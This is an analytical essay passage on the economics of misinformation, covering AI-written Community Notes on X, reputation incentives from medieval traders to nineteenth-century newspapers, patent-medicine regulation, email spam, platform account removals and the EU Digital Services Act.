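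According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues, who run the programme at X, report that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86%.

The largest of these writers is X's own. In four weeks of June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes shown. It works in stages:

1. It collects posts on which users have requested a note, or under which they have asked X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true.
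2. A small model predicts which posts could earn a visible note and discards most of the rest.
3. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post and write up to three drafts apiece, and a scoring model picks the best draft from each.
4. Further models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike or whose sources don't match the post.
5. Once a note has at least three ratings, another model deletes it if it looks likely to fail.

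The widest feed contained 682,889 posts. The writer drafted notes on about 77,000 of them and submitted notes on about 9,000. X eventually showed notes on 946.

This applies the method of choosing the best of many drafts to correction. X also rewards approval directly. An AI account whose helpful notes exceed its rejected ones by 10% of its recent output may post 50 notes a day, and one that reaches 20% may post 500. Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories earned credit for output, whereas these accounts earn it for convincing people who usually disagree with each other. That is a much better target, but it still differs from accuracy, because the writer loses no credit for an error that neither side notices.

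AI-written Community Notes win approval more often than notes written by people. R Street found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that got a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes were approved, compared with 68.5% of human notes.

Part of this lead comes from the choice of posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. X showed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes. The 18.0% is twice the overall human rate in R Street's data, presumably because many users had already asked for notes on these posts.

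But the human notes had usually appeared earlier and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18). Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral wording. The AI notes' advantage was largest among centrists and smaller on the right.

Raters complained that a note wasn't needed more often for AI notes than for human ones, and no other complaint showed a larger gap between the two. On the same posts, they gave this reason in 36.6% of less favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI tended to take jokes, satire and opinions literally. Raters called the notes incorrect about equally often, in 24.0% of less favourable ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones.

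None of these figures is an error rate in the ordinary sense, because none comes from experts who checked the notes. The closest to an error rate comes from a 2024 study, cited by Miller and colleagues, in which Allen and colleagues found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study predates the AI writers.

The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-drafted note that wrongly dated a new video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. X never showed the note publicly, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Raters blocked another AI note, which gave January 2021 as the end of Donald Trump's presidency and apparently failed to account for his second term.

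### Whether checking keeps pace with generation

R Street's figures allow a rough estimate of how much less volunteer time a visible correction takes when AI writes it. Volunteers rated human-written notes 908 times for each one that X showed, and AI-written notes 304 times. At R Street's assumed minute and a half per rating, that is about 23 hours of volunteers' time for a human note and 7.6 hours for an AI one.

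If a person needs between 20 minutes and two hours to write a note, and X shows one note in eleven, each visible note also takes between 4 and 22 hours of writing. Even if AI writing took no time, the total would still be about 8 hours, down from somewhere between 26 and 45.

This is a three- to sixfold improvement, though some of it again reflects easier posts. The remaining work is almost entirely human judgement, which doesn't get cheaper when models do, and which propagandists don't need. Better prediction can make the raters' time go further, and X's own note writer already produces 52% of visible notes with only 22% of all ratings.

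X could let AI rate notes too. That would remove the bottleneck of human rating, but a note's approval would no longer show that it had persuaded people who disagree with each other, and models that make the same mistakes would approve them in one another's notes. The present system is also vulnerable, because someone could run fake accounts that spend months rating like opponents and then agree on the notes their operator cares about.

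The cost of checking claims has fallen more than the delay. Half of the posts in X's widest feed were more than three hours old when they arrived there. Drafting a note in minutes doesn't help much if users take hours to request one and raters take hours more to judge it.

Checking comes closest to keeping pace when old claims return in new words. A propagandist can reword a vaccine myth a thousand times for almost nothing, but an investigation already done covers every version, so a model only has to recognize the claim and cite the answer. Li and Bakker's writer had its clearest advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful.

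Claims about new events are harder to check because the evidence doesn't exist yet. More computing power can't supply the account of a witness who is still in hospital. A model searching for support may find a similar older event instead, which would explain the Boston error. Miller and colleagues report that notes written by people still do well on fast-moving subjects.

AI-made pictures are another difficult case. Li and Bakker found little or no ratings advantage for AI writers on posts about AI-generated content, though the AI writer they tested had no specialized tools for detecting such content, and those might help. R Street suggests that AI writers have a natural advantage here because they label posts as manipulated media three times as often as people do, but this doesn't show that the labels are correct.

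However good models become, they may be unable to check claims about private facts. If a post says that a hospital sent an uninsured patient home, the hospital holds the records that could settle the matter and may not be allowed to release them. Anyone can invent a thousand such stories, and outside checkers can't disprove them without the records.

Paltering poses the opposite problem, since every fact in a misleading message may be public and correct. Notes can in principle supply what a post leaves out, and AI writers describe 80% of their notes as adding missing context. But a good note of this kind depends on seeing what readers will wrongly conclude, and AI writers often misjudge what a post means. Raters from both sides then have to agree that the omission matters. A note under the story of the healthy doctor who died after a vaccination could have pointed out that one death doesn't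 show how common such deaths are, but many raters might have objected that the story never claimed they were common.

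## Reputation: making speakers bear the cost of being wrong

Checkers can examine only a small share of messages, but a speaker who expects to be caught some of the time may stay honest if the penalty is large enough. Economists study this incentive with repeated games, in which people deal with one another many times and remember what happened.

### When honesty pays

Suppose that being trusted brings a speaker an income of *v* each week, and that δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the speaker values next week's income compared with this week's. A speaker who is impatient or may soon leave the business has a low δ. A lie brings a one-time gain *G*, after which nobody trusts the speaker again. Honesty then pays if

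*G* < δ*v* / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the value today of all the future income that the lie would destroy.

Suppose a local news site earns $100 a week from readers who trust it and discounts future income by 5% a week (δ = 0.95). That future income is worth $1,900 today, so a false story that brings in $1,000 isn't worth publishing if readers are certain to find out. But if readers discover only half of all lies, the expected loss falls to $950 and the false story becomes profitable. Reputation can therefore deter lying without every story being checked, as long as enough lies are caught.

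If the owner can close the site, reopen it for free under another name and win readers' trust at once, the lie carries no penalty and the owner can repeat it every week. Readers can restore the penalty by ignoring every new site for a while. In this example, they would have to ignore them for 15 weeks before the owner's lost income exceeded $1,000, and honest new sites would also earn nothing during that time.

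Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheat gains two points and the cooperator loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, the average player stays for ten rounds and could earn ten points. When players can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes, they can still sustain cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players take advantage of them. The average player loses about half a point this way. In a large population, no other stable arrangement does much better.

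The distrust also does harm that the model leaves out. Friedman and Resnick describe a girl calling herself Kim who spent months deceiving an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. Many parents stopped posting after they found out. The group began to verify its members, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

Making new accounts wait before they are trusted is a weak deterrent when software can run them in the meantime. A language model can write 15 weeks of harmless posts for a thousand accounts at once. An operator who then uses one account for a lie loses only the cost of preparing a replacement, which may be a few cents. To deter such an operator, each new account has to require money or a real person's time.

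### Letters and courts in medieval trade

A medieval merchant in Egypt who shipped pepper to Sicily relied on an agent there to sell it, and couldn't check whether the agent reported the price truthfully. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) studies how the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, dealt with this problem. Its main evidence is letters and other documents from a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo.

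Greif concluded that an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing the business of the whole group. The other merchants had a selfish reason to refuse to hire him. An agent whom nobody else would hire had little to lose by cheating again, so he was riskier to hire than someone with a good reputation.

One trader, Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a fellow trader's money. He complained in a letter that his correspondent was now ashamed to receive mail from him. Another, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold a partner's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain with the partner, although the law didn't require it and he was planning to do less business with him.

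Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that an exclusive coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. In their view, some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, but it had no clear membership and worked alongside the law, much as such networks did among European merchants. They think Khallūf may simply have wanted to end a partnership without trouble.

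Greif (2012) responds to the examples one by one in *The Maghribi traders*. He says he never denied that the traders used courts, only that courts were the main thing keeping distant agents honest. By his count, the secondary works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to show how often traders went to court, in which case the small number of cases doesn't show that they seldom did.

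Later work has not settled the matter. Goldberg (2012) describes the same merchants using both gossip and legal mechanisms. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small World Networks*, analysed more than 200 letters and found that the traders' network of close local clusters joined by a few long-distance ties could have enforced good conduct with little or no help from public courts. This does not show that reputation was enough in practice, but even Edwards and Ogilvie accept that it helped enforce good conduct.

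The letters also show a weakness in the system, which relied on accusations being true. Abūn eventually cleared his name but still struggled to find partners, according to research that Greif quotes. Accusers' own reputations gave some protection. When a trader in Fustat accused a Tunisian agent of keeping the proceeds of a sale, the head of the North African Jewish community reassured the agent that the accuser had done this before and that people remembered. Anonymous accounts have no such history, so anyone who can easily create them can also easily damage an honest speaker's reputation.

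Gossip works less well when traders rarely meet the same partner twice and have few acquaintances in common. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, proposed a solution based on the great fairs of medieval Champagne. In their model, a private judge keeps a record of traders who have cheated and not paid compensation:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a small fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
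2. A trader who has paid the fee and is then cheated can bring a complaint, and the judge may award damages.
3. The judge can't force anyone to pay, but records those who don't, and later traders refuse to deal with them.

The second step gives people a reason to pay for checking, because only those who have checked can complain. Readers of online news have no comparable reward. The model shows that such a system could have worked, but the counts of Champagne also ran public courts at the fairs, so merchants did not have to rely on records alone. For the system to work, a cheat also had to be recognizable when he came back.

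### American newspapers from 1870 to 1920

In the nineteenth century, American newspapers became much cheaper to print and, by several measures, more honest. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) uses data on daily newspapers in 152 large cities. In 1870, 11% of these papers were independent of a political party. By 1920, 62% were, or 40% excluding papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic". On the broader definition, independent papers' share of circulation rose from 26% to 73%.

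A newspaper can call itself independent and still be biased, so Gentzkow and colleagues also measured language. They searched scanned newspapers, mostly from small towns, for words such as "slander", which editors wrote when dismissing unwelcome reports. They divided each word's count by that of "January", a neutral word, to adjust for changes in the amount of text. "Slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s and a thirtieth as often in the 1920s. "Honest" became about half as common. General changes in style may explain part of this, since "honest" also declined in books, though about half a century earlier.

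They then compared how leading papers covered two scandals that embarrassed Republican administrations. In the Crédit Mobilier affair of 1872, a newspaper published a letter suggesting that a congressman had sold railway-construction shares to his colleagues as bribes. Of eight papers that supported President Grant, four did not directly report that the letter existed in the weeks that followed, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. The pro-Grant papers used "lie" and similar words about 1.6 times in the opening paragraphs of the average article, more than five times as often as papers hostile to Grant.

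By 1922, when the Teapot Dome scandal over leases of naval oil reserves began, such language had almost disappeared from news reports. But three Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks, and three others printed only one of the eight main facts. Suppression outlasted open abuse, perhaps because readers notice an insult more easily than a missing story. Still, most city readers could by then buy an independent paper that covered the scandal.

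Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change with a simple condition. A newspaper prints a story that hurts its own side if

*C*(*a* − *c*) > political cost of printing it

where *C* is the number of extra readers the story attracts, *a* is the advertising income per reader and *c* is the cost of printing a copy. Suppose a story would attract 5,000 extra readers, each worth one cent after printing costs, and a party would pay $200 to keep it out. The paper earns $50 by printing the story, so it takes the party's money. If the city grows until the story attracts 20,000 extra readers, and cheaper paper raises the margin to two cents, the story earns $400 and the paper prints it.

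Conditions did change in this direction. Wood pulp replaced rags in papermaking, and the real price of newsprint fell by about four fifths between 1870 and 1910. Faster presses cut fixed costs per page to about a fifteenth of their 1870 level by 1890. Daily circulation nationwide rose from 2.6 million to 33 million by 1920. Advertising grew from half of newspaper income in 1880 to 64% in 1910.

These trends happened together, so Gentzkow and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. They found that independent papers gained more in cities that grew faster, which rules out explanations based on fixed differences between cities. But population growth predicts only about a third of the rise in independent papers' share of circulation. The proportion of papers that were independent rose most in the 1870s, after the Grant scandals, and in the 1910s, during a period of political reform, so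 public anger at corruption may have mattered too.

Petrova (2009) is a better test of advertising's role. She found that newspapers were more likely to be independent of political parties where advertising rates were higher. To check that independence wasn't causing the higher rates, she used differences in rates caused by local rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, and got similar results. This supports a causal effect of advertising on independence, though independence is not the same as accuracy. In 1872 the *New York Herald* had a very large circulation and was one of the least informative newspapers that Gentzkow and colleagues examined.

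The newspaper case shows that messages can become cheaper without becoming less accurate. However, the model of that case assumes that papers can suppress stories but can't invent them, so it doesn't cover the choice to fabricate, which concerns us most here. Also, although each copy became cheaper to print, a fast press cost $20,000 to $25,000 in 1850, its successors cost $40,000 to $80,000 in the 1890s, and big papers were hiring more reporters. An owner with a large plant and a well-known title had a great deal of future income to lose (a large *v* in the repeated-game condition) and could not easily start again under another name. Language models make it cheaper both to write articles and to invent publications to put them in, so a dishonest publisher has less to lose.

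### What one false story costs today

Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, measured how much trust a source loses by sharing a falsehood. In their first experiment, 1,040 Americans read three or four stories from an invented news outlet or acquaintance and rated, on seven-point scales, how reliable the source was and how likely they were to pay attention to it again. A second experiment, with 1,532 people, used political stories:

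| Type of story | Trust lost by adding one false story to three true ones | Trust gained by adding one true story to three false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Not political | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Favours the reader's party | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Favours the other party | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Trust was much easier to lose than to gain. Readers punished a false story that favoured their own party about as heavily as any other, which is evidence against the idea that partisans don't care whether such stories are true. But they were more willing to give a discredited source another chance if it was on their own side.

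These figures probably overstate the penalty for a plausible falsehood. Altay and colleagues chose false stories that most people found implausible, with an average accuracy rating of 2.35, compared with 4.16 for the true ones. Readers who don't recognize a story as false have no reason to trust its source less. In the experiments on AI persuasion, people hardly noticed false claims and sometimes gave higher ratings to the AI that made them.

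The sources were also strangers to the participants, and people may be more lenient toward a familiar figure they are loyal to. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019) showed people corrections of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not change.

Altay and colleagues also asked people how much money they would want for sharing false stories from their own social media accounts. About two thirds wanted at least $10, even when the story favoured their party. Participants asked for less if an anonymous account would share the story, so worry about their reputation seems to be part of the reason. But in a smaller experiment with stories about COVID-19, 71% wanted payment for sharing the average false story and 57% wanted it for the average true one,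 so much of the reluctance was about sharing any news. 9% of participants would have shared every false story for free, which fits the finding that a small minority posts most false news.

Audiences can reward people who earn a living from attention for things other than accuracy. UNESCO's *Behind the Screens* (2024) surveyed 500 online content creators in 45 countries. Sixty-two per cent did not routinely check information before sharing it, and the most common way to judge a source's credibility was by its likes and views. Such an influencer has a reputation to protect, but it may be for being entertaining or loyal to a cause. In that case *v* is high, but a false story doesn't put that reputation at risk.

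*Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) models people who decide whether to share uncertain news and then receive likes or negative comments. In the model, people with unreliable sources learn from the feedback to stop sharing. But the model predicts that more fake news spreads when people share to build a reputation than when they care about accuracy.

### Signed media

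If audiences can hold speakers accountable for past statements only when they know who is speaking, better ways to prove identity should help. The most developed system for pictures and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed the file. It then computes a digital fingerprint of the contents and signs it with a secret key. If someone later alters the contents, the fingerprint no longer matches.

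The signature shows which device or organization signed the file, not whether the picture supports the claim next to it. A genuine, signed photograph of a crowded hospital corridor can still mislead if someone posts it with the wrong date. The keys also have to be secure. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for one of its cameras after a photographer showed that the camera would sign an image it had not taken.

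An unsigned picture is suspicious only once most honest people sign theirs. Suppose 10% of the pictures in a feed are fake and 1% of the fakes carry a valid signature. If 10% of genuine pictures are signed, 11% of unsigned pictures are fake, so a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing signature. The fake share of unsigned pictures rises to 69% if 95% of genuine pictures are signed.

Adoption has been uneven. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign every photograph by default. But signatures don't help viewers if platforms remove or hide them. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication of its origin, in the video's description. Text is harder to authenticate because anyone can copy the words without the record. Signing is most useful to speakers with a good reputation,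 such as a hospital that wants people to recognize forged announcements.

### Proof of personhood

Some speakers need to stay anonymous, including patients and people who report wrongdoing at work. Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each person one pseudonym per community, for life, without anyone learning whose it is. They explain the method with envelopes, although a real system would use encryption:

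1. A person writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside.
2. The issuer checks that this person has not had a pseudonym before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter.
3. The person opens the envelope and uses the signed letter to prove that the pseudonym is valid.

Someone expelled from a community can't return under another certified name, and others can distrust uncertified accounts. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation, and newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment before others cooperate with them. Entry fees work less well when people differ in wealth, because a fee high enough to deter a rich propagandist would also keep out honest people who are poor.

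Modern versions of this idea are called proof of personhood. The best-known project, World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises to stop anyone from registering twice. Such a system makes false crowds more expensive but not impossible. In the earlier example, one operator used 300 fake accounts to give a rumour a majority. With proof of personhood, the operator would have to rent 300 people's credentials. At an invented price of $20 each, that would cost $6,000, which a government or a well-funded campaign could easily pay. Proof of personhood also does nothing about real supporters who post AI-written messages from their own accounts, and it makes lying risky again only if communities remember which pseudonyms have misled them.

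### AI labels

A label that identifies a message as AI-generated is a much weaker aid to reputation, because it doesn't show who is responsible for the message. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested such labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The labels made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

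Labels seem to have even less effect on how persuasive arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025), about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted opinion by nearly ten points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written them made no detectable difference to that shift, perhaps because people judged the argument on its content. Headlines give readers little to judge besides the source, which may be why labels matter more there.

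Where labels do lower trust, they can penalize the wrong people. A hospital that labels its AI-drafted posts may lose some credibility, even if its staff checked every fact. Someone spreading a rumour about the hospital can leave the label off, and may seem more believable if readers assume that a person wrote any unlabelled post.

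## Sanctions: law, platforms and payment systems

Losing trust means little to a speaker who has no reputation or can easily discard one. Courts, regulators, platforms and banks can still penalize such a speaker for lying by imposing fines, closing accounts or refusing to process payments.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a lie if

*pF* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from the lie. If a false advertisement earns $1,000 and regulators catch one advertiser in ten, the fine has to exceed $10,000. In principle, doubling the fine makes up for halving the chance of being caught. In practice, criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty, and a fine that exceeds everything the offender owns adds nothing.

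Cheap generation changes both the profit from false messages and the expected penalty. Suppose a false message earns one cent and costs 0.9 cents to make, so that ten thousand messages bring a profit of $10. If the cost falls to 0.01 cents, the profit rises to $99, and the expected penalty has to be about ten times as large to outweigh it. But each message also gives investigators another chance to trace the operator. If each message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being traced, the chance that at least one is traced is about 10% for a hundred messages and more than 99.9% for ten thousand. This assumes that the chances are independent, which they aren't if the operator uses the same method to hide the source of every message.

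A large operation also needs things that language models don't make cheaper. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, Thomas, Huang and colleagues describe online crime as dependent on specialists who sell services to one another. Someone running a campaign may need accounts, web addresses, hosting and a way to take payments. Penalties applied to these services can work even if nobody can inspect all the messages.

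### Patent medicines

In the late nineteenth century, American manufacturers used mass advertising to sell secret-formula remedies for cancer, tuberculosis and epilepsy. People called them patent medicines, although few had patents. Newspapers relied heavily on income from this advertising, which helped free them from political parties. But many contracts allowed the advertiser to cancel if the state passed a law that hurt the medicine trade, which gave newspapers a reason to oppose regulation.

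Magazines broke the story in 1905. In *Collier's*, Samuel Hopkins Adams estimated that Americans spent $75 million a year on these products, and reported that a popular tonic called Peruna was 28% alcohol. The *Ladies' Home Journal* printed a photograph of Lydia Pinkham's gravestone. She had died in 1883, but advertisements still invited women to write to her for advice.

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act the next year. Makers had to state on the label how much alcohol, morphine, cocaine and certain other drugs a medicine contained, and could not make false statements on it. By a common estimate, sales of medicines containing opiates fell by about a third within a few years, though the exposés may have caused part of the drop. The Act did not cover newspaper advertisements, and the maximum fine for a first offence of shipping a mislabelled medicine to another state was $200.

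In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the US Supreme Court then made the Act much less effective against false cures. The case concerned labels that presented a medicine as a cure for cancer. The court ruled that the Act prohibited false statements about what a medicine was, but not about what it would do. Justice Holmes, who wrote the opinion eight years before his *Abrams* dissent, doubted that Congress had meant to settle questions on which medical opinion differed widely.

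President Taft asked Congress to close the gap, writing that "there are none so credulous as sufferers from disease". Congress responded with *An Act To amend section eight of the food and drugs Act* (1912), known as the Sherley Amendment. It covered claims of cure only if they were both false and fraudulent, so prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive. The court upheld the amendment in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916), which concerned a supposed tuberculosis cure called Eckman's Alterative.

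Intent to deceive was hard to prove. Banbar, an extract of the horsetail plant, was a worthless treatment for diabetes, a disease that insulin could control by the 1920s. The government showed a jury the death certificates of people whose testimonials had appeared in Banbar's advertising. The government still lost, because it could not prove that the seller didn't believe the product worked.

Two laws in 1938 changed this. The Wheeler–Lea Act gave the Federal Trade Commission power over false advertisements for medicines. It covered paltering as well as outright lies, because it counted an advertisement as false if it misled people by leaving out important facts. Newspapers escaped liability if they told the commission who the advertiser was.

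The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act removed the need to prove intent and required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress passed it after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Under the old law, the government could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol, and the manufacturer paid $26,100 in fines.

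Congress did not require evidence that a drug worked until 1962. Regulators then reviewed products already on sale under the 1938 rules. By 1984 they had reached decisions on most of 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, almost a third, ineffective. Many useless products, including some from respectable companies, had stayed on sale despite decades of penalties for false claims.

The biggest change over these years was that the cost of checking moved from the government to drug companies. Under the Sherley Amendment, the government had to investigate each false cure after people had begun to buy it. After 1962, a company had to pay for the evidence before it could sell a drug, so inventing more remedies no longer gave regulators more to disprove.

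### Email spam

Spam is the closest precedent for nearly free messages. In the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the US Congress put unsolicited commercial email at more than half of all email, up from an estimated 7% in 2001. The Act banned false headers and misleading subject lines, but spam's share kept rising. The security company Kaspersky put it at about 85% in 2009 and 47% in 2024. Companies measure spam differently, so the early and late figures aren't strictly comparable.

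Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how much money spam made by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked home computers. They changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a copy of an online pharmacy that they controlled. The copy showed an error message when visitors tried to pay, so nobody lost money. In 26 days they recorded the following:

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
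|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy emails sent | 347,590,389 | |
| Emails accepted by recipients' mail servers | 82.7 million | 24% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.013% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.27% |

The 28 orders were worth about $2,700, or less than $8 per million emails. Spammers who rented a network at the going rate of about $80 per million would have lost money, so the researchers inferred that Storm's operators were probably sending the spam themselves. Since the team had altered only about 1.5% of the network's output, the whole pharmacy campaign may have earned around $7,000 a day.

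A business with such small margins is sensitive to any increase in cost. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have exceeded the income from Storm's pharmacy campaign. Using a language model to write a different email for each recipient could also be too expensive. At the lowest price in *VEX-Bench*, a million model-written articles would cost about $1,000. If emails cost a tenth as much, a million would cost about $100, more than 12 times what the campaign earned per million emails. Spammers using language models would therefore have to persuade many more recipients to buy, or send the same email to thousands of people.

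Early spam filters mainly compared an email's words with those in known spam. Spammers responded by misspelling words or putting the text in a picture, and language models make rewording even easier. Email providers also score senders by their past behaviour, and building a good record for a domain takes longer than rewording a message. Since 2024, Google has required anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to prove which domain the messages come from and to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail fell by 65% in 2024.

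Shutting down spammers' infrastructure reduced spam sharply but briefly. When internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California, in November 2008, worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds. It returned to its earlier level within months because the spammers found other hosts.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a part of the business that was harder to replace. They followed nearly a billion links from spam, made more than 100 purchases and traced where the money went. The sellers had many web hosts and domain registrars to choose from, but a few banks processed payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, software and imitation luxury goods. According to Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales* (2011), three banks served most of the trade. One bank in Azerbaijan handled over 60% of the team's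 purchases.

A spammer can register a new domain in minutes, but opening a new merchant account requires paperwork and a bank willing to take the risk. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* describes a proposal by researchers for Visa and Mastercard to refuse to settle payments to accounts that known spammers used.

Trademark owners bought counterfeit goods, identified the bank that took the payment and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed the effects over two years in the markets for counterfeit medicines and software. Many sellers lost their merchant accounts and struggled to replace them. One complained on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Those who stayed in business began screening customers to keep out investigators, and lost genuine sales as a result.

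Cutting off access to payment systems hurts only people who sell something. Networks of false websites funded by advertising are similarly vulnerable, because they need an advertising company to pay them. A government spreading a rumour about an election isn't vulnerable in either way, because it doesn't need to make money from its readers.

### Lawsuits over election claims

After the 2020 US presidential election, Fox News broadcast false claims that machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had switched votes. Dominion sued for defamation, and in April 2023 Fox agreed to pay $787.5 million. That December, a jury ordered Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's former lawyer, to pay $148 million to two Georgia election workers whom he had falsely accused of fraud. The broadcaster Newsmax settled with Dominion for $67 million in 2025.

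Sums like these could make a large broadcaster more careful. Fox Business cancelled its most prominent programme promoting claims of election fraud the day after another voting-machine company, Smartmatic, sued Fox in February 2021, although Fox said the change was already planned. But the Dominion settlement came 29 months after the election. In Monmouth University polls, about three in ten Americans said Joe Biden had won through fraud, both just after the election and two months after the settlement.

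American public figures who sue for defamation have to prove that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, a test almost as demanding as the Sherley Amendment's. Dominion could meet it because Fox employees had privately ridiculed the claims in messages that the court made them hand over. Defamation law also requires an identifiable victim, so nobody can sue over a claim that unnamed foreigners voted illegally. Giuliani's case also shows that penalties have limited effect when they exceed what a person owns, since he filed for bankruptcy within days of the verdict.

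### Removing accounts and income

Platforms can act faster than courts. In one study, researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, or roughly four cents each. They used the accounts to train a program that recognized others from the same sellers, and Twitter then suspended millions. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were already suspended on delivery. Two weeks later, the share had fallen to 50%, and prices had not changed.

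Removing real people with large audiences may have a longer effect, because they can't replace their followers as easily. McCabe and colleagues (2024) studied Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, using a panel of more than half a million users. Links to misinformation sites became less common, including among users who had followed the removed accounts but stayed on the platform. The election dispute ended at about the same time, which would have reduced such sharing anyway.

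The *New York Times* found that daily visits to the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's website and views of his videos fell by about half, from 1.4 million to 715,000, within three weeks of his removal from Facebook, YouTube and Apple in August 2018. Broniatowski and colleagues (2023), however, found that Facebook's removal of anti-vaccine pages and groups did not reduce overall engagement with anti-vaccine content. Facebook also removed some pro-vaccine content.

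There is less evidence about cutting off advertising income. Ahmad and colleagues (2024) found advertising on about three quarters of the misinformation websites they studied. Companies that bought advertisements through automated exchanges were about ten times as likely to have them appear on such sites as companies that didn't, and many of their managers did not know this was happening. The exchanges are therefore a promising place to act. But the study did not test how many sites would close without this income, and some could turn to donations or merchandise.

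### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. It requires them to act on illegal content they know about, assess and reduce risks such as election manipulation, and give researchers access to data. It doesn't ban false statements in general. The European Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for violations.

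The Commission imposed the first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches, concerning X's paid blue check mark, its register of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator UKE, explains that X had no duty to verify its users but broke the rules by suggesting that it had done so. The Commission could reach its decision without judging whether any post was true.

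X had been selling the check marks for three years by then. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the breaches. But X and Elon Musk were also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision that imposed the fine, and in September the US government asked to join the case on their side. The Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) calls the fine "regulatory overreach" and objects in particular to holding Musk and his other companies liable. Their case is the first challenge to a DSA penalty to reach the court, so the ruling will affect how much other companies fear the Act.

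*AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese shopping site has to pay €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. This was the largest DSA fine as of July 2026, and it did not concern news.

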